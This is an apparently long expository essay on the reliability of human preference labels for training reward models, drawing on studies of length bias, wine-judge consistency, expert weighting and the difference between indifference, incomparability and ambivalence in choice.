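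The lawyers were clearly not all following L's rule. If they had been, the better document would have won 99% of the original comparisons and none of the later ones. But how much longer the better document was didn't seem to matter much. In the original comparisons, it won between 64% and 71% of the time whether it was longer by a few words or by a few thousand. This fits better with the lawyers having a rough impression that one document was longer than with their preference growing steadily as content was added.

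*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of automated judges in several languages, reports that people picked the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer responses in another dataset, too small for length alone to predict which response people chose. Figures like these don't show how many raters follow a rule. Everyone might pick the longer response 60% of the time, or 20% of raters might always pick it while the rest ignore length. In the first case each label contains some information about quality, but in the second a fifth of the labels contain none. Researchers need enough labels from each person to tell these cases apart.

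Statistical corrections for length have the same limitation. Arena, which runs a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, adds style features to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y) + γ·z)

Here r is the score of the chatbot that wrote the answer, z is the difference in a feature such as length, and γ is that feature's average influence on votes. Length had the largest influence of the features Arena examined. *SciArena* (2025) compares γ for length on four voting sites, and reports 0.14 for questions about scientific literature, 0.25 for general chat, 0.27 for questions about images and 0.33 for answers based on web searches. If γ is the effect of a lead of one standard deviation, as is usual in such models, an answer with that lead in length gets between 54% and 58% of the votes against an otherwise equal answer.

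The SciArena team interprets its low coefficient as a sign of more reliable votes. That may be right, but people searching the web may also have better reasons to want a long answer. The evidence on citations supports the team's interpretation more directly. Users of *Search Arena* (2025) preferred answers with more citations and could be swayed by citations that didn't support the claims next to them. For scientific questions, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred more varied sources but fewer citations, and marked answers down when in-text citations didn't match the reference list, a pattern that simply counting citations would not produce.

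A confident tone can mislead raters too. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive a model's answers were and found that people preferred the assertive ones and that the tone distorted their judgments of errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI partner sometimes expressed doubt about a correct contribution. People rated the correctness of such contributions at 59 out of 100, compared with 82 when the AI expressed no doubt. The AI expressed misplaced doubt only 13 times, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A developer could test raters for this habit with pairs in which the correct answer sounds hesitant and the wrong one sounds confident.

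Position seems to matter much less to people. They chose the second response almost exactly half the time in the 27,734 comparisons analysed in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026). A few raters who always pick the left could be cancelling out a few who always pick the right, but only about 1% of people in the Danish travel survey always picked the same side.

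### Raters who want longer answers

Some people who always pick the longer response will have read both and wanted more detail. If such a rater treats every 100 extra words as worth one unit of quality, they will choose a response that is 300 words longer unless the shorter one is more than three units better. If no shorter response in the task is better by enough to outweigh the difference in length, their choices will be identical to L's. The Danish researchers had the same problem with people who always took the cheapest route, whose choices showed only that they valued time at less than the lowest price on offer.

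Offering a wider range of trade-offs solves this. If the longer response has 30 extra words but is two units worse, the rater who values detail will pick the shorter one, since 30 words are worth only 0.3 units to them, while L will still pick the longer one. Padding should also help tell them apart, because people who want detail rarely want filler. Someone who truly values length above everything else would choose the same responses as L on every test, and the only way to tell them apart would be to ask.

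Reducing the influence of length on the learned reward for all raters is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), two methods weakened the link between length and reward, but both made the reward model worse at predicting people's preferences overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people favoured the longer response.

The rater who sincerely wants detail should get a full vote, but no extra weight for being perfectly consistent. Their consistency shows that length matters to them far more than the differences in quality they saw, not that they care more than other raters about which response wins. Length is also easy to compare, and people choose consistently in easy comparisons even when little depends on the choice. L's labels should get no weight because they contain no information about what L prefers. But L may still care about the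 finished system, so it would be better to ask L again with clearer instructions or shorter sessions than to leave L's preferences out.

### Labels from a language model

Raters can also avoid judging by pasting both responses into a chatbot and copying its answer. In a 2023 study, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers used language models for a writing task. The share may be lower for preference labelling, because picking between two responses takes less effort than writing, but today's models are much better and easier to use, which could raise it.

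In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), an automated labeller judged the same 493 pairs of statements twice and picked the same winner 98.6% of the time. A person would need a β·d of about 5 to be that consistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the statements, the winner changed in almost 9% of pairs, so some of the consistency came from seeing the statements in the same order both times.

Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, proposes treating unusually stable labels as a warning sign that a machine produced them. Shvets divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption", doing this three times per myth at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Three language models did the same task ten times each. Shvets measured agreement between repeats with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement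 is perfect. Across the three myths, kappa for the labels was between 0.17 and 0.29 for Shvets, who had invented the labels, and between 0.50 and 0.85 for the models.

Shvets placed the boundaries between segments more consistently, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73. The proposed warning sign is therefore that supposedly human labels are as stable as the boundaries.

This evidence is very weak because it comes from one person and three texts. On one myth, one of the models had nearly the same gap between boundaries and labels as Shvets. The models also repeated the task almost immediately, while Shvets waited weeks or months. Shvets avoids this problem by comparing boundaries with labels from the same sessions, but a rater who picks between two responses doesn't mark boundaries. A developer would have to rely on the stability of the choices alone, and would then suspect honest raters with clear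 preferences as well as people who copy from a chatbot.

Checking whether raters agree with each other could make the problem harder to notice. In the data from *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, language models agreed with each other about 80% of the time but with people only about 70% of the time. Raters who secretly used chatbots would therefore tend to confirm each other's labels, even if they used different chatbots. Their labels would also reflect the models' biases. In *PRIMEAPE*, automated judges picked the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, more often than people did, and in 15% of comparisons they picked whichever response came first, even after the researchers swapped the order.

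## Expert judges: steadiness, discrimination and accuracy

Someone who always picks the longer response is steady without being skilled. Skilled judges should also be steady because they notice the same things each time, and people often trust consistent experts more for this reason. Wine competitions are a good place to test whether skilled judges are steady, because the judges are mostly professionals who taste without seeing the label, and an organiser can pour them the same wine again without telling them.

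### The same wine three times

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a flight (round) of 30 wines, some of which appeared three times. The three glasses of each repeated wine came from the same bottle, so the wine itself was unlikely to explain a difference in score.

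About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine a Bronze on one tasting and a Gold on another. Judges were steadier about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. This may be because a fault such as a smell of vinegar is easier to recognise than excellence, rather than because they cared more about bad wine.

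A judge can appear steady by luck. If a judge picked at random among four awards (none, Bronze, Silver and Gold), three glasses of the same wine would get the same award 1 time in 16. If a test also accepts two neighbouring awards, such as Silver and Gold, the random judge would pass 34% of the time. In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013), Hodgson and Jing Cao calculated these chances for stricter and looser tests, and applied the tests to judges at a major competition. Few judges passed, and many who failed had extensive experience in the wine industry.

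Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, suggested that a judge should need a weighted kappa of 0.7 to count as an expert. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Fewer than 30% of the judges reached 0.7, both in Hodgson's data and in a separate study by Richard Gawel and Peter Godden.

Steadiness also didn't last. Improbable Research's *Judging and whining about the judging of wine* (2013) quotes Hodgson telling *The Observer* that judges who were consistent one year "were ordinary the next year". If 7 of 70 judges are steady each year and one year's result doesn't predict the next, then on average fewer than one of those seven will be steady again the following year. A competition that gave the seven extra weight that year would mostly be rewarding luck.

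The scores still contain information. Bodington (2021), in *Rate the Raters*, compared the ratings that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines and found strong positive correlations for most judges. About 10% of the judges gave ratings that Bodington couldn't distinguish from random. But this method measures agreement with other judges, so a judge with settled but unusual taste could look random too.

### Three ways for a judge to differ

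When two judges disagree about a wine, one may be a generous scorer, one may be unable to taste the difference between good and ordinary wine, or one may be having an erratic day. Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, separated these as bias, discrimination and variation, and used them to find out why particular judges at a US competition disagreed with the rest. A simple formula shows the difference:

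score = a + c·q + e

Here q is the wine's quality on a scale that all the judges share. The constant a is the judge's bias, c is how strongly the judge's score responds to quality, and e is a random error that changes from tasting to tasting. Variation is the typical size of e.

An organiser can subtract a judge's known bias, and can average out variation by having the judge taste again. More tastings don't help if c is zero, because the judge's average score will then be the same for every wine.

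When a judge compares two wines instead of scoring them, a cancels out, because adding two points to every score changes no comparison. The choice then depends on the discrimination c times the difference in quality, plus the difference between two random errors. A judge with twice the discrimination and twice the variation of another will therefore make the same choices with the same probabilities. The slope β, estimated from choices between pairs, measures discrimination relative to variation and can't separate the two.

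A bias towards one kind of wine doesn't cancel out, though. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) reviews evidence that red wines tend to get higher ratings than white ones, and that judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told they came from California. In one of the studies it covers, knowledgeable tasters were more prone than others to favour wines because of their place in the tasting order.

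A judge who discriminates poorly between wines can look steady. In *Observations on Wine Judging*, Pucilowski (2019), the chief judge at the competition where Hodgson ran the tests, considers it the mark of a poor judge to give only Bronze and Silver medals, and complains that this keeps such judges close to everyone else and lets them adjust their scores to agree. A judge like this could choose between the two medals at random and still always pass a repeat test that accepts neighbouring awards.

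According to a summary from UC Davis, most judges in Gawel and Godden's study were consistent because they told the wines apart and gave them widely different scores. Nearly two thirds of the judges were better at telling red wines apart than white ones, possibly because they used colour as a cue to quality.

AI raters who choose between two responses can't give a middle score, so if they see no difference, they have to guess or use a rule.

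### The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index

In many fields nobody has an answer key against which to check the experts. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out that this is often why people need experts in the first place. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index for such cases, which combines discrimination and steadiness:

CWS = variance between different items / variance across repeats of one item

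In the usual version of the ratio, the numerator is the variance of the judge's average scores for the items, multiplied by the number of repeats. The denominator is the variance of the repeated scores for each item, averaged over the items. The table shows the calculation for three invented judges who each taste three wines twice.

| Judge | Wine 1 | Wine 2 | Wine 3 | Between wines | Across repeats | CWS |
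|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, tells the wines apart | 82, 84 | 88, 90 | 94, 96 | 72 | 2 | 36 |
| Steady, scores everything alike | 88, 89 | 89, 89 | 89, 88 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Erratic | 80, 92 | 95, 83 | 86, 98 | 18 | 72 | 0.25 |

For the first judge, the average scores are 83, 89 and 95. Their variance is 36, and doubling it for the two tastings gives 72. Repeated scores differ by two points, so their variance is 2, and the index is 72/2 = 36.

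The second judge is the steadiest of the three, so a test based only on repeats would rank this judge first. The index doesn't, because this judge's scores hardly depend on the wine. (If the judge gave every glass exactly 89, both variances would be zero and the index would be undefined.) The erratic judge's averages differ between wines, but no more than expected from such noisy scores. With plenty of data, a judge who can't tell the wines apart will have an index of about 1, so the difference between 0.5 and 0.25 isn't meaningful here.

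A high index still doesn't prove that a judge is right. Suppose the first judge gave the best wine 83 and the worst 95. The index would still be 36, because the formula doesn't include the wines' true quality. A judge who measured only sweetness could have an equally high index, and so could a rater who scored chatbot responses by counting their words. Good judges of quality should have a high index, but the index doesn't distinguish them from people who reliably measure something else.

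Psychologists have checked the index on tasks that have right answers. Among 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the ranking by index correlated at about 0.5 with the ranking by accuracy. Among 12 golfers putting at a target, the correlation was 0.68. The golfers' accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.89, with how close they came to the group's average shot for each target. That makes sense when everyone is aiming at the same spot and most of them are fairly good, but closeness to the group average would be a poor test of whether someone with unusual tastes knows what they like.

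The index did worse with pilots. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups' scores on the index didn't differ significantly, and scores were unrelated to flight experience. The index may have missed the pilots' expertise, or flying may have taught them less about judging weather than expected.

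### A medical warning in the wrong tone

There is a good case for giving experts more weight when there is a fact to get right. Fingerprint examiners, for example, decide whether two prints come from the same finger. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* presents data in which experts were right 83% of the time and novices 59%. Weighted by the log-odds of being correct, an expert's judgment counts for ln(83/17) = 1.59 and a novice's for ln(59/41) = 0.36. One expert should therefore count for about 4.4 novices, if their errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand.

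But most chatbot responses mix facts with matters of taste. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether they can also take ibuprofen. A chatbot warns them that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and tells them to ask a pharmacist first. The warning is correct, but the tone is stiff and formal. Of the five raters who judge the response, one is a pharmacist, who agrees with the warning and likes the formal tone. The other four think the warning is mistaken because shops sell ibuprofen without a prescription, and they prefer a friendlier tone.

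If the raters are as accurate as the fingerprint experts and novices, the pharmacist's judgment on the warning has a weight of 1.59, slightly more than the other four raters' combined 1.46. In practice the gap should be larger, because the other four made the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement adds much less evidence than four independent judgments would.

The pharmacist's training is no reason to prefer the formal tone. The other four raters prefer a friendlier one, and they aren't wrong. If the developer gave the pharmacist a weight of 4.4 on every question, the formal tone would win by 4.4 to 4. That weight helps protect the patient from bad advice, but using it for tone would impose one person's taste on the other four.

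Experts can know something about other people's tastes. An experienced teacher may predict better than a student which explanation the class will find clear, and a developer can check that prediction by asking the class. Some people, including many wine drinkers, also want to learn from experts what to like, and might happily defer to them. This would justify giving extra weight to an expert whom the users had chosen to follow, but not to whichever experts the developer hired.

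*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports that reward models often give too much credit for length or for agreeing with the user, and too little for factual correctness. It attributes much of this to unreliable human feedback, including gaps in annotators' knowledge. The simplest remedy would be to ask about correctness separately and give experts more weight only on that question.

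### Experts and ordinary raters in MultiPref

Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on MultiPref, a dataset that can be used to compare experts with other raters. They explain that each of its 10,461 pairs has four labels, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field. The raters also judged truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so a developer could give the experts' judgments more weight on truthfulness alone.

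The four raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that in about 39% of pairs, raters favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. Agreement between raters, measured with weighted kappa, was only 0.27.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two groups' overall preferences. The two experts who judged a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so simply hiring experts doesn't produce a single expert opinion. With only two raters in each group, a majority verdict on those pairs depends on how one breaks ties. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed and the two crowdworkers also agreed. In 23.6% of these, the experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers', and in 9.2% the two groups picked opposite winners. (In the other cases, one group called a tie.)

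Ordinary differences between people could produce the 9.2% even if expertise had no effect. Suppose all four raters come from one population, in which 82% prefer one response in each pair and 18% prefer the other. If we ignore ties and count only cases where the first two raters agree with each other and so do the last two, the first two will pick a different winner from the last two about 9% of the time. Real pairs differ in how clear-cut they are, so this doesn't prove that expertise had no effect. A better test would be to shuffle the "expert" and "crowdworker" labels among the four raters of each pair and see how far the 9.2% falls.

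Jha has stronger evidence that the groups differ systematically. Three language models acting as judges each agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha first suspected that label noise caused this gap, but withdrew that explanation because the judges with the least noise had the smallest gap. The cause remains unknown. Neither comparison shows which group was right, or whether they disagreed about facts or about style.

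Replacing the crowdworkers' labels with the experts' didn't change the ranking of the six chatbots in the dataset. Individual disagreements largely cancelled out, so win rates typically shifted by only about two percentage points, and most of the chatbots were too far apart for that to matter. Jha estimates that with ten chatbots spread over the same range, at least two would swap places 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual labels, so a stable ranking is little evidence that it would learn the same thing from either group.

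### The expertise problem in reward learning

In 2022, Daniels-Koch and Freedman called the difficulty of learning from raters who specialise in different things the expertise problem. *The Expertise Problem* defines expertise as a rater's ability to judge reliably by their own underlying preferences and represents it with the slope β, which can differ from question to question.

The researchers tested the idea with four simulated raters, or "teachers", who judged clips of simulated machines. The tasks were to balance a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged figure walk. Each teacher was reliable about some kinds of clips and close to guessing about others. They compared sending each question to a random teacher with sending it to the teacher with the steepest slope for that question.

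| Task | Random teacher | Most expert teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 396 (± 338) | 756 (± 334) |
| Walking | 259 (± 186) | 890 (± 95) |

The numbers are the trained systems' average final scores over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The gain on the walking task is large and clear. The size of the gain on the pole task is quite uncertain because the results varied so much between runs.

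Choosing experts worked this well partly because of two features of the simulation. The program had access to every teacher's slope, which a developer working with people would have to estimate, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge. All four teachers also had the same preferences, though Daniels-Koch and Freedman's definition of expertise allows for different ones, so the most reliable teacher was always the best one to ask. The simulation also leaves out the confident expert with a mistaken belief, who would have a steep slope and give the same wrong answer every time.

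Later work has refined how a system chooses whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) selects the teacher whose answer should be most informative. Freedman and colleagues add a cost for asking, so the system must decide at each step whether to ask a teacher or act on what it already knows. They recognise that people's values can differ, but leave how to combine them to social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each teacher a separate slope for each category of question and chooses both the question and the teacher, though it concentrates on the case where the slopes are already known.

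A less reliable teacher can be more informative. Suppose we need to find out whether one response is better than another by one unit or by three. A teacher with a slope of 50 will pick the better response almost every time in either case. A teacher with a slope of 1 will pick it 73% of the time if the gap is one unit and 95% of the time if it is three. We can therefore estimate the size of the gap from the noisier teacher's repeated answers, whereas the steadier teacher's show only which response is better.

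## Equal options, unrankable options and mixed feelings

We can infer the size of a utility gap from a noisy rater's repeated answers only if the rater prefers one of the options. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to move their father, who has dementia, into a care home against his wishes. One response prioritizes his safety and the other his wishes. Three raters judge this pair ten times each, and each picks the safety response five times.

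The first rater is indifferent: they find the responses equally good and would happily let someone else choose. The second finds the responses incomparable because safety and freedom seem too different to weigh against each other. The third is ambivalent. They made this decision for their own mother last year and still feel torn between strong reasons on both sides. The three raters' records are the same, and the rule σ(β·d) gives them all a utility gap of d = 0.

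Indifference and incomparability describe the result of a comparison, while ambivalence describes the reasons that go into it, so an ambivalent person may also be indifferent or unable to rank the options. Suppose the advantages of each response are worth 0.1 units to the first rater and 10 units to the third. The advantages cancel, so the net gap is zero for both raters. Shubatt and Yang's ratio divides the net gap by the sum of the advantages on both sides, which is 0.2 for the first rater and 20 for the third. The ratio is zero for both, so their choices look alike.

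If the torn rater's reasons cancel, then d = 0 is correct for this pair, since the rater would lose as much as they gained from swapping one response for the other. But the torn and indifferent raters could still value a third response differently. A response that explained how to keep the father safe at home might have the advantages of both, making it better than either by 10 units for the torn rater and by 0.1 for the indifferent one.

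### A slightly higher salary

Philosophers have a test for telling indifference from incomparability. Suppose someone is choosing between careers as a paramedic and as a music teacher, each of which pays $50,000, and doesn't prefer either. The ambulance service then raises its offer to $50,500. If this person was indifferent, they should now prefer the paramedic job, because it is better than the original offer, which was exactly as good as teaching. Many people would still be undecided, which suggests that they weren't indifferent.

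With x for the original paramedic job, x⁺ for the better-paid one and y for teaching, the argument is:

if x and y are equally good, and x⁺ is better than x, then x⁺ is better than y

Someone who prefers x⁺ to x but not to y must therefore deny that x and y are equally good. The inference holds only if the person cares about the improvement, so a one-cent raise would not be enough.

Philosophers disagree about what the person's indecision does show. One view is that no comparison between the two careers is true. Ruth Chang argued instead, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), that options like these can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In one of Chang's examples, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. They don't seem equally creative either, because a slightly more creative Michelangelo still wouldn't clearly be more creative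 than Mozart. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, though, and one can imagine a long series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, that runs from the bad one up to Michelangelo. Chang argues that such a small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Since neither is more creative and they aren't equal, Chang concludes that they are related in a fourth way.

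The premise about small steps is the weak point. Similar reasoning would show that nobody becomes bald by losing one hair at a time. Chang anticipates this objection and argues that the cases differ, but someone who thinks comparability can fade gradually has little reason to accept the premise.

Others reply that one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the person just doesn't know which. Donald Regan defended a view of this kind in 1997. Suppose the person thinks the paramedic job could be better or worse by anything up to $20,000 a year, with every value in that range equally likely. The raise then increases the chance that it is the better job from 50% to only 51.25%, which would explain why they still can't say which is better.

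This explains why the person can't judge, but not why they would hesitate to choose. The paramedic job is now better by $500 on average, so someone who had to decide today and went by averages would take it. Chang also gives examples where there seems to be nothing left to find out, such as whether a cup of coffee tastes better to you than a cup of tea. You may have tried both, prefer neither, and still not prefer a slightly improved tea to the coffee. This is persuasive if people know their own tastes well, but people often contradicted themselves over simple gambles in the lottery experiments, which gives some reason to doubt that they do.

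The difference between uncertainty and parity matters to a developer because a rater who is only uncertain may settle on a response after learning some facts or thinking for longer. If two responses are on a par, more facts won't help the rater choose.

The test is also hard to run on people who choose noisily. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an improvement worth β·d = 0.1 raises an indifferent rater's chance of choosing the improved option from 50% to 52.5%, and a researcher would need about 1,600 choices to put that rate two standard errors above an even split. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, describe indifference in standard random utility models as thin because any change in utility breaks it. But a small change has almost no visible effect on choices.

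Comparing the improved option x⁺ with the original x is much easier than comparing it with y, because it involves no trade-off. A rater with a complete ranking might therefore pick x⁺ over x 98% of the time but over y only 52% of the time. This pattern looks just like incomparability, even though it arises only because the second comparison is harder.

### What a third option reveals

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, work out what indifference and indecisiveness each imply for random choice. An indifferent person has a complete ranking and chooses at random among the options tied at the top. An indecisive person cannot rank some options against each other, and chooses at random among the options that no other available option beats. With only two options, both people may split their choices evenly, so a researcher needs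 a third option to tell them apart.

| Choice | Indifferent between x and y | Indecisive about x |
|---|---|---|
| x or y | 50% x | 50% x |
| x or z | 100% x | 50% x |
| y or z | 100% y | 100% y |

Indifference can't produce the choices in the last column. If this person were indifferent between x and y and between x and z, they would also be indifferent between y and z, yet they always pick y over z. This is the salary test if x is teaching, z is the original paramedic job and y is the better-paid one. Ok and Tserenjigmid generalize the test by treating a person as indifferent between two options only if both compare in the same way with every other option.

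Another possible cause is experimentation, where people know what they like best but occasionally try something else. Ok and Tserenjigmid assume that such people still choose the better of two options more often. An exact 50:50 split then implies that the two options rank equally, so experimentation alone can't explain the three raters' records.

The tests for indifference and indecision depend only on which options a person ever chooses, not on how often, unlike the account of experimentation. Someone who picks x over y 99% of the time passes the formal test for indifference, although Ok and Tserenjigmid think a strict preference with occasional mistakes is more plausible. The Bradley–Terry model never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so anyone whose choices follow it always passes. Ok and Tserenjigmid present their conditions as necessary rather than sufficient, but the conditions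 may not even be necessary for real raters, who sometimes click the wrong button.

A reward model fitted to the indecisive pattern also predicts preferences the rater doesn't have. Suppose a rater splits evenly between responses A and B, splits evenly between B and a version of A with a typo corrected, and picks the corrected A over the original 95% of the time. If each comparison occurs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put the corrected A about 0.66 above B, and B about 0.66 above the original A. These scores imply that the rater will pick the corrected A over B, and B over the original A, 66% of the time in each case. The rater has neither preference, but correcting the typo moves A from below B to above it in the model's scores.

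### Paying to postpone a choice

Experimenters have looked for incomparability by letting people postpone a decision at a small cost. In *Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006), people chose between lotteries and sure amounts of money over two sessions, with a small bonus for committing in the first (Danan, 2005, *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*). Someone with a clear preference should commit and take the bonus, and so should someone who is indifferent, since they lose nothing by picking either option. People still postponed, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that their preferences were significantly incomplete.

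Someone who can rank the options today may still pay for a delay because they think their preference could change by next week, for example if an unexpected bill made a sure payment more attractive. Treating postponement as evidence of incomparability assumes that this isn't the main reason people postpone. The experiment is better evidence against indifference, since an indifferent person who expected to stay indifferent would have no reason to give up the bonus.

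Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, asked whether people contradict themselves less when nobody forces them to choose. They recall a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop, found two attractive encyclopedias and left with neither, although he would have welcomed either one alone. Someone who has to choose between two such options may pick one today and the other tomorrow.

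In two experiments, students in St Andrews chose from five headsets with similar prices but different features. They saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset every time, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each person, who then made a final choice from it, and one person in four won the headset they chose. In the second experiment, winners started with £8 and lost £6 if their final choice contradicted their earlier choice from that menu, but only 50p if they had deferred on it.

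People who could defer were generally more consistent in the choices they made than people who had to choose. Most of those who deferred departed from the standard model of rational choice mainly by hesitating rather than by contradicting themselves. Among those free to defer, the ones who did so scored higher for indecisiveness on a personality questionnaire. Indecisive people were also more likely to be inconsistent when they had to choose.

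In the first experiment, people could try on the headsets before their final choice, so some may have deferred to get more information. The second experiment offered no new information, though people could still use the delay to think. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished "tentative" incompleteness, which comes from limited information, from "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from unresolved conflicts of value. Deferral alone doesn't show which kind someone has.

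People who defer choose more consistently partly because they can skip the menus where they are most likely to be inconsistent. They may be no better at judging the rest. When developers make raters pick an option from every pair, raters can't defer, so a low consistency score may show only that a rater saw many pairs they couldn't rank.

People defer for other reasons too. In Penn Today's *People More Likely to Defer Making Decisions the Longer They Wait*, the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia explains that deferral is more common when the options involve large trade-offs and when people like them equally. Someone choosing between cruises to Alaska and the Caribbean might defer for either reason. Across seven experiments in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2015) found that people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, whatever the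 options were and even when waiting gave them no extra flexibility. The people who care most may therefore be the most likely to leave a question unanswered.

### Choosing both, or neither

A researcher can distinguish a tie from a failure to rank if people may also choose several options at once. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) gave 282 people 50 menus of two, three or four bundles of gift cards, and analysed the choices of 273 people. Everyone could choose as many bundles as they liked. One group had to choose at least one, while the other could defer, as in the headset experiments.

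The payments gave people a reason to answer honestly. Each person started with £2.40 and made a final choice from one randomly drawn menu. They kept all the money if they picked something they had ticked before, £1.20 if they picked something else, and £2.10 if they had deferred. Someone who ticked everything got a random bundle and kept the £2.40, so ticking everything did no harm if all the bundles were equally good but was risky if one was worse.

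Gerasimou then looked for the ranking that best explained each person's choices. Two bundles count as tied if the person always ticks or rejects them together when both are available. The sign that someone can't rank two bundles depends on how they handle hard choices. People who defer unless one option is at least as good as all the others will never tick either bundle while the other is available. People who accept anything that no other option beats may tick only the first bundle in one menu, but tick the second in another menu that also contains the first. This pattern is less conclusive, because a ranking with no ties can explain the same choices.

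A person's choices counted as well explained if the best ranking predicted all 50 with no more than five errors, counting a partly correct prediction as a fraction of an error. In 10,000 simulations of random choice, the lowest total was about 14 errors.

| Best explanation | Had to choose (138 people) | Could defer (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | 61 (44%) | 30 (22%) |
| Incomplete ranking, accepts anything unbeaten | 16 (12%) | 7 (5%) |
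| Incomplete ranking, defers without a clear best | 0 | 37 (27%) |
| None of these | 61 (44%) | 61 (45%) |

In the published summary of the data, Gerasimou (2026) reports that complete rankings best explained the choices of 33% of people across both groups, and incomplete rankings those of 22%. Nearly 80% of the people whose choices fitted one of the explanations had at least one tie. Of the 37 people in the table who deferred when no option was clearly best, 30 had both ties and pairs they couldn't rank. So the same person can be indifferent about some pairs and unable to rank others, and a label such as "indecisive rater" would hide this.

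The classes weren't very stable. When Gerasimou analysed the first and second 25 decisions separately, 65% of the well-explained people in the group that had to choose fell into the same class in both halves and overall, compared with only 20% in the group that could defer. Some people may have worked out their preferences during the experiment, since 23% of the group that could defer went from an incomplete ranking to a complete one and only 11% went the other way. But 25 decisions are also not many for choosing between three explanations, and a developer would be unwise to classify raters on this basis.

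As in the headset experiments, people who could defer contradicted themselves less. Of these people, 13% (17 people) were perfectly consistent in the choices they made, compared with 4% of those who had to choose. Fourteen of the 17 had deferred at least once.

Slower people were less consistent, with a correlation between average response time and inconsistency of 0.35 in one group and 0.45 in the other. This fits the drift-diffusion model, in which clear preferences lead to quick and consistent choices. Gerasimou also suggests that quick people may have higher cognitive ability, or that slow people may be more prone to second thoughts. The inconsistent people weren't rushing, so a developer who assumes that inconsistent raters are careless could check their response times. Someone who spends a long time on a pair and then contradicts an earlier answer may be finding the choice hard.

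### Conflicting beliefs about abortion

People have more reason to feel torn over abortion than over gift cards. In *When Core Beliefs Collide* (1993), the political scientists Michael Alvarez and John Brehm argue that people may be unsure what they want because their principles conflict. They used the 1988 General Social Survey, which asked Americans whether abortion should be legal in particular circumstances, such as after a rape or when a family is too poor to support another child. Someone who believes that a woman has the right to decide about her own body, and also that life begins at conception, has reasons to answer both yes and no.

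An ordinary statistical model of yes-or-no answers predicts which way each person leans and assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy. Alvarez and Brehm used a heteroskedastic probit, which lets the noise differ from person to person. In simplified form:

P(yes) = Φ(m/s), where s = exp(γ₁ × conflict + γ₂ × information)

Here m is how far a person's beliefs lean towards yes, and s is how widely their answers scatter around that lean, so 1/s plays the same role as the slope β. γ₁ should be positive if people are torn between their values, because more conflict means more scatter, and γ₂ should be negative if they are uncertain, because information reduces the scatter.

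Suppose two people both have m = 1 and s = 2, so each has a 69% chance of saying yes. One lacks facts about the subject. After reading about it, their s falls to 1 and their chance of saying yes rises to 84%. The other already knows the facts and is torn between two principles. More reading leaves their s at 2 and their chance at 69%, or could raise s by supplying new arguments for both sides.

The abortion answers fitted the account based on conflicting values. Alvarez and Brehm (1997) later used the same method in *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?* and got the opposite result. They tested several core beliefs that might conflict, including individualism and authoritarianism, and concluded that variation in people's attitudes came from uncertainty rather than ambivalence. This makes the abortion result more credible, because it shows the method doesn't find ambivalence in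 every controversial subject.

The numbers are less certain. Researchers had difficulty replicating the 1995 version of the abortion study and a study by another political scientist. They attributed the difficulties to inaccurate statistical software, errors in the published results and formulas, undocumented settings, and problems with how the original researchers had coded and archived their data.

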